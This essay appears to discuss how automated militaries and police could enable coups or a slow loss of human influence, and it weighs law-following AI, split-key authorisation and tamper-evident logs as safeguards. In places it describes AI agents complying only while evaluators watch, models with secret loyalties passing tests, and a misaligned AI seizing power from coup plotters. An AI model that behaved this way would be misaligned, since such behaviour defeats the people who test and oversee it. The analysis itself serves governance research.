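Kulveit and colleagues expect human influence to fade slowly, without anyone plotting to seize power. In their scenario, governments automate their security forces and offices because rival states are doing so, and because machines are cheaper and don't take bribes. Crime may fall and public services may improve. But a government that no longer needs its citizens as soldiers, workers or taxpayers has less reason to listen to them, and better surveillance lets it stop protests before they grow. Elections might continue but have less and less effect on what the government does. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that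 live on oil revenue instead of taxes and so can be less responsive to the public. In their worst case, even politicians lose control of the state.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could use AI to seize power quickly and with very little human help. The AI might be openly loyal to one leader, or its developers might have secretly trained it to serve them. A small group might also have sole access to the most capable systems. The plotters wouldn't need to automate the whole army first, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other units stayed out of it.

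The two dangers call for different remedies, because a ban on military AI that answers to one person would make a coup harder but do little about a decline in which every step is legal. A comment on the forum version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a coup could also backfire on the plotters. In the comment's scenario, they would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use people to control it, which would give a misaligned AI an opportunity to take power for itself.

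### Leipzig, Manila and Beijing

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's communist government, which had assembled some 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen. Many people expected a massacre, but the forces let the march pass. Some militiamen had refused to report for duty, but local officials made the more important decision. Without clear instructions from Berlin, they chose not to attack such a large crowd. If the forces on the street had been automated, those officials would still have been in charge, but they would not have had to wonder whether their men would obey.

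Manila in 1986 is a clearer example of soldiers refusing orders. After President Ferdinand Marcos claimed victory in a fraudulent election, his defence minister and a senior general mutinied, and huge crowds surrounded their camps to protect them. Marines in armoured vehicles stopped rather than drive through the crowds. A marine colonel with artillery aimed at one of the camps then stalled when his superiors ordered him to fire, whereas an obedient automated force would probably have fired. A helicopter unit sent against the rebels landed and joined them, and Marcos fled the country on 25 February.

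One officer's refusal achieves little if the government can replace him. In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against the protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. The authorities removed him, and a court martial later sentenced him to five years in prison. His army went in under other commanders, and the troops killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that nonviolent campaigns were more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides. Some of them probably changed sides because the government was already losing, so the correlation overstates how much their refusals achieved. Still, even if soldiers rarely refuse orders, not knowing how many will obey is enough to restrain a ruler.

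### Arming a fleet without recruiting anyone

Giving machines already in service the power to use force would make a coup easier to keep secret, because fewer people would have to know about it. Suppose a plotter needs 500 armed men, and each man he approaches has a 1% chance of reporting him. The probability that none of them reports him is less than 1%. If he can use machines instead and needs only five people, perhaps an official who approves software updates and a few engineers, the probability is about 95%. The real chances wouldn't be independent, but the number of people who have to know still matters a great deal.

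The public might have accepted the machines for another purpose, such as watching borders or carrying supplies. They would already be parked near government buildings, and nobody would find them suspicious. Soldiers would never receive an order to take part, so those who might have refused would not have the chance.

Giving machines the power to use force after deployment is easiest when they already carry weapons and only their software or orders restrict them. A plotter with 5,000 camera robots would still need guns, ammunition and people to fit them, and some of those people would ask why. Semi-autonomous military drones are therefore a greater danger than unarmed police drones.

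An unarmed transport fleet can still help a coup by blocking bridges or stranding loyal troops. In 1917, when General Lavr Kornilov sent troops towards Petrograd, the Russian capital, railway workers diverted and blocked their trains, and the troops never reached the city in force. An automated railway controlled by Kornilov's allies would have delivered them. A government worried about systems that do not refuse orders should therefore examine its logistics as well as its weapons.

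### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Engineers could try to build AI systems that can refuse orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want governments to use only AI agents that will refuse to break important laws for the people they serve. They call the alternative an "AI henchman", an agent that obeys the law only when getting caught breaking it would hurt its boss.

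In one scenario, set in 2032, an American president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge and make the attack look like the work of foreign hackers. Human officers might have refused the order or told someone about it. AI agents designed to follow the law would refuse it because murder is illegal.

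Earlier proposals required programmers to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think a modern AI model can instead read the law in ordinary language, look up recent rulings and consult a lawyer in difficult cases. Developers would train it to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal methods when carrying out legal ones. The agent would have to reach a minimum score on a test of how well it follows the law before a government could use it in a sensitive job. Legislators could also declare that any official act by an untested agent has no legal effect. That would help against an unlawful tax demand, but it couldn't reverse physical harm, such as a shooting.

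Punishment works less well on machines than on people. A soldier who obeys a criminal order may go to prison, but an AI agent has no fear of that. Its victims may also have nobody to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who withholds a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. Under American law, the prisoner can sue a human warden but not an AI warden, and the state may be immune.

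The tests may miss the most dangerous systems. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) warns of "performative compliance", where an agent follows the law while evaluators watch and breaks it when oversight weakens. A model with a secret loyalty could likewise pass every test, then break the law when whoever it secretly serves orders it to. An update after testing could also remove a model's refusals.

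Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026) explains that American soldiers have to obey only lawful orders and must disobey manifestly unlawful ones, but that these rules don't fully reflect the legal limits on a government's power to go to war. A machine with the same legal duties as a soldier might therefore refuse to shoot prisoners yet take part in an illegal invasion.

A more fundamental problem is that a machine that followed only the law might have obeyed orders that people in Leipzig and Manila could not bring themselves to carry out. Those who held back weren't simply applying the law. East German law gave the police wide powers against unauthorised marches. In the Philippines, Marcos could legislate by decree, and a lawyer could have defended an order to attack mutineers in their camp.

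Designers could also give machines moral limits, but citizens disagree about morality, so a company would be choosing whose morality its weapons followed. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law because elected legislators write it and courts can settle disputes about it. This is a strong reason in a democracy, but they acknowledge that in an autocracy, law-following AI could become a tool of repression, for instance by reporting dissidents as the law required.

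### Who decides what is lawful

An AI agent that relied on its own reading of the law might reach a conclusion that no judge would accept. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore consider having it predict what a court would decide. The prediction would have to be honest, without counting on a bribed juror or a presidential pardon. But many rules that bind a president never come before a court, so the agent would have few rulings to base a prediction on.

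The government could also interpret the law for its own machines. The American president can already issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through Justice Department lawyers. If those interpretations also bound the machines, a president could disable the safeguard with a memo. If they didn't, Congress would be requiring the president to use agents that sometimes overruled his reading of the law, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether the Constitution allows that.

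Letting courts make the final decision would concentrate power in a different way, because a single judge could change the behaviour of every government AI agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. But a panel takes days or weeks, and a coup may be over in a night, so the agent needs a rule to follow until the panel decides.

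The safest rule probably depends on the order. If a president told armed drones to surround the legislature, they could stay on the ground until a court ruled, because waiting would seldom do much harm and obeying could end the democracy. But troops under attack can't wait for a court to rule before drones defend them. A short list of orders that need outside approval, such as orders to use force against lawmakers, judges or unarmed protesters, would be easier to test than a general duty to obey the law, but it would miss any abuse that the people writing it hadn't thought of.

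### When the machine is wrong

An army needs its weapons to work when a commander gives a lawful order. According to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, an autonomous weapon that wrongly refused to attack a lawful target could endanger the allies relying on it. A weapon that attacked too readily would kill civilians, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

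Unlawful orders are rare, so most refusals could be mistakes. Suppose commanders give a million orders, of which ten are plainly unlawful. A machine that refuses 99% of the unlawful orders and only 0.1% of the lawful ones would correctly refuse about ten and wrongly refuse about 1,000. Soldiers would soon demand an override button. If a commander could press it without anyone else's approval, the machine would no longer restrain that commander.

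The short list helps here too, because orders to use force against a parliament are rare and almost always unlawful. A machine that refused all of them would make few mistakes, but it would still need correct information. A president could falsely tell the drones that terrorists had taken over the parliament. In a disputed election, two people might both give orders as president. Soldiers can be fooled in the same ways, but they can also check what they are told by calling home or talking to the crowd.

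Refusing orders does not always benefit the public. In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower sent soldiers to Little Rock, Arkansas, to protect nine Black students entering a school that the state's governor had tried to keep all-white. The order was lawful but very unpopular with local white residents. A force that refused every order many people disliked would have left those students unprotected.

In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard consider whether a military robot should refuse orders that are manifestly unlawful, or even ones that seem unethical. "Manifestly unlawful" is the better threshold for a weapon because it leaves doubtful cases to people who can answer for them. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) makes the similar point that a machine with the wrong values can do irreversible harm by disobeying, using the example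 of HAL 9000, the fictional spaceship computer that turns on its crew.

Arthur Holland Michel raises a different objection in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*. He argues that a person whose weapon refuses an illegal order has not chosen to follow the law, and so has lost some capacity to comply with it. This matters for judging the commander, but much less to the people she would have killed. A stronger, practical version of the objection is that commanders who expect the machine to catch illegal orders may stop checking whether their orders are legal.

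American companies also have a legal reason for caution. In its September ruling against Anthropic, the D.C. Circuit counted training a model to refuse tasks as manipulating it, though the full court may still rehear the case. A legislature could resolve much of this conflict by writing the required refusals into law. The army would then know which orders a weapon would refuse before buying it, and neither the vendor nor the president could change the list alone.

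### Several keys, open logs and a limit on automation

Split authorisation means that a machine accepts certain changes only if several people approve them. Each approver holds a separate cryptographic key, and the machine rejects any update or order that lacks enough valid signatures. For example, arming a police fleet might require three of five keys, held by the police, the city council, a court, an independent inspector and the state government.

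Suppose each keyholder has a 10% chance of being corrupt and, separately, a 90% chance of being reachable in an emergency.

| Approval needed | Chance that corrupt keyholders could approve alone | Chance that enough keyholders are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 10% | 90% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 99% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring three of five keyholders to agree is both safer and more dependable than relying on one. This assumes that the keyholders are independent, which they wouldn't be if one president had appointed them all. The choice of keyholders also matters. In American nuclear missile crews, two officers must act together to launch a missile, which guards against a rogue officer, but the president alone can order the launch.

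Requiring three signatures suits rare changes, such as adding a weapon, sending a military fleet into the country's own cities or changing whose commands the fleet obeys. It could not be done before every shot. A plotter could try to avoid the requirement by replacing the computers inside the machines, but that would take many more people than a software update.

Logs would help legislators and courts find out who had used this power. Each machine could record its orders, refusals and software changes, and send copies to bodies outside the army's control. If every entry includes a code calculated from the previous one, anyone with a copy can detect a deletion. Armies will want to keep current operations secret, so judges and a few legislators with security clearances might see the records first. A log read a month later won't stop a coup, so the most serious changes should trigger an immediate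 alert to them. Blycha and colleagues note that governments have affirmed that autonomous weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command. Such a chain identifies who gave an order, but only outsiders with access to the records can hold the person at the top accountable.

A country could also limit how much of its force it automates. It would be better to require that human units near the capital be able to defeat the automated ones than to set a simple percentage, because machines that made up only 10% of an army could still carry out a coup if they were most of the troops in the capital. Software updates make automated forces harder to count, since an update might let thousands of drones that now need pilots operate without them.

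Competition with other countries will create pressure against any such limit. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will conclude they should replace people with AI systems, which are faster and possibly cheaper. It suggests that rival countries might each insist that the other keep humans in control, since a fully autonomous enemy force could be more dangerous than one run by hostile people. Inspectors would find human control hard to verify, because a drone looks the same whether or not a pilot is flying it.

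### Human forces also carry out coups

Sceptics can reply that human soldiers are a poor safeguard. They carried out nearly every coup in history, including the one that overthrew Chile's elected president in 1973. At My Lai, Vietnam, in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between some of the soldiers and the villagers and got a few people out, but most of the men on the ground took part in the killing or did nothing to stop it. Heller's complaint that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier also applies here.

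Refusing orders can also help a coup. In March 1920, when right-wing troops marched into Berlin, leading German generals refused to defend the elected government. Civil servants then refused to work for the plotters, and a general strike ended the coup within days. Obedient machines might have stopped the coup at once if the government had controlled them, but if the plotters had controlled them, the machines could have done the work that the civil servants and strikers refused to do.

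Automation could therefore make coups by military officers rarer but make it easier for a president to stay in power illegally. That might be an improvement in a country with frequent military coups and a trustworthy government. But a different, less trustworthy government may control the machines ten years later.

Machines still need people to charge, repair and reload them, and those people can refuse. Their refusal matters more in a long conflict than in a coup that lasts one night, when the batteries are already full and the mechanics don't know what the machines are about to do.
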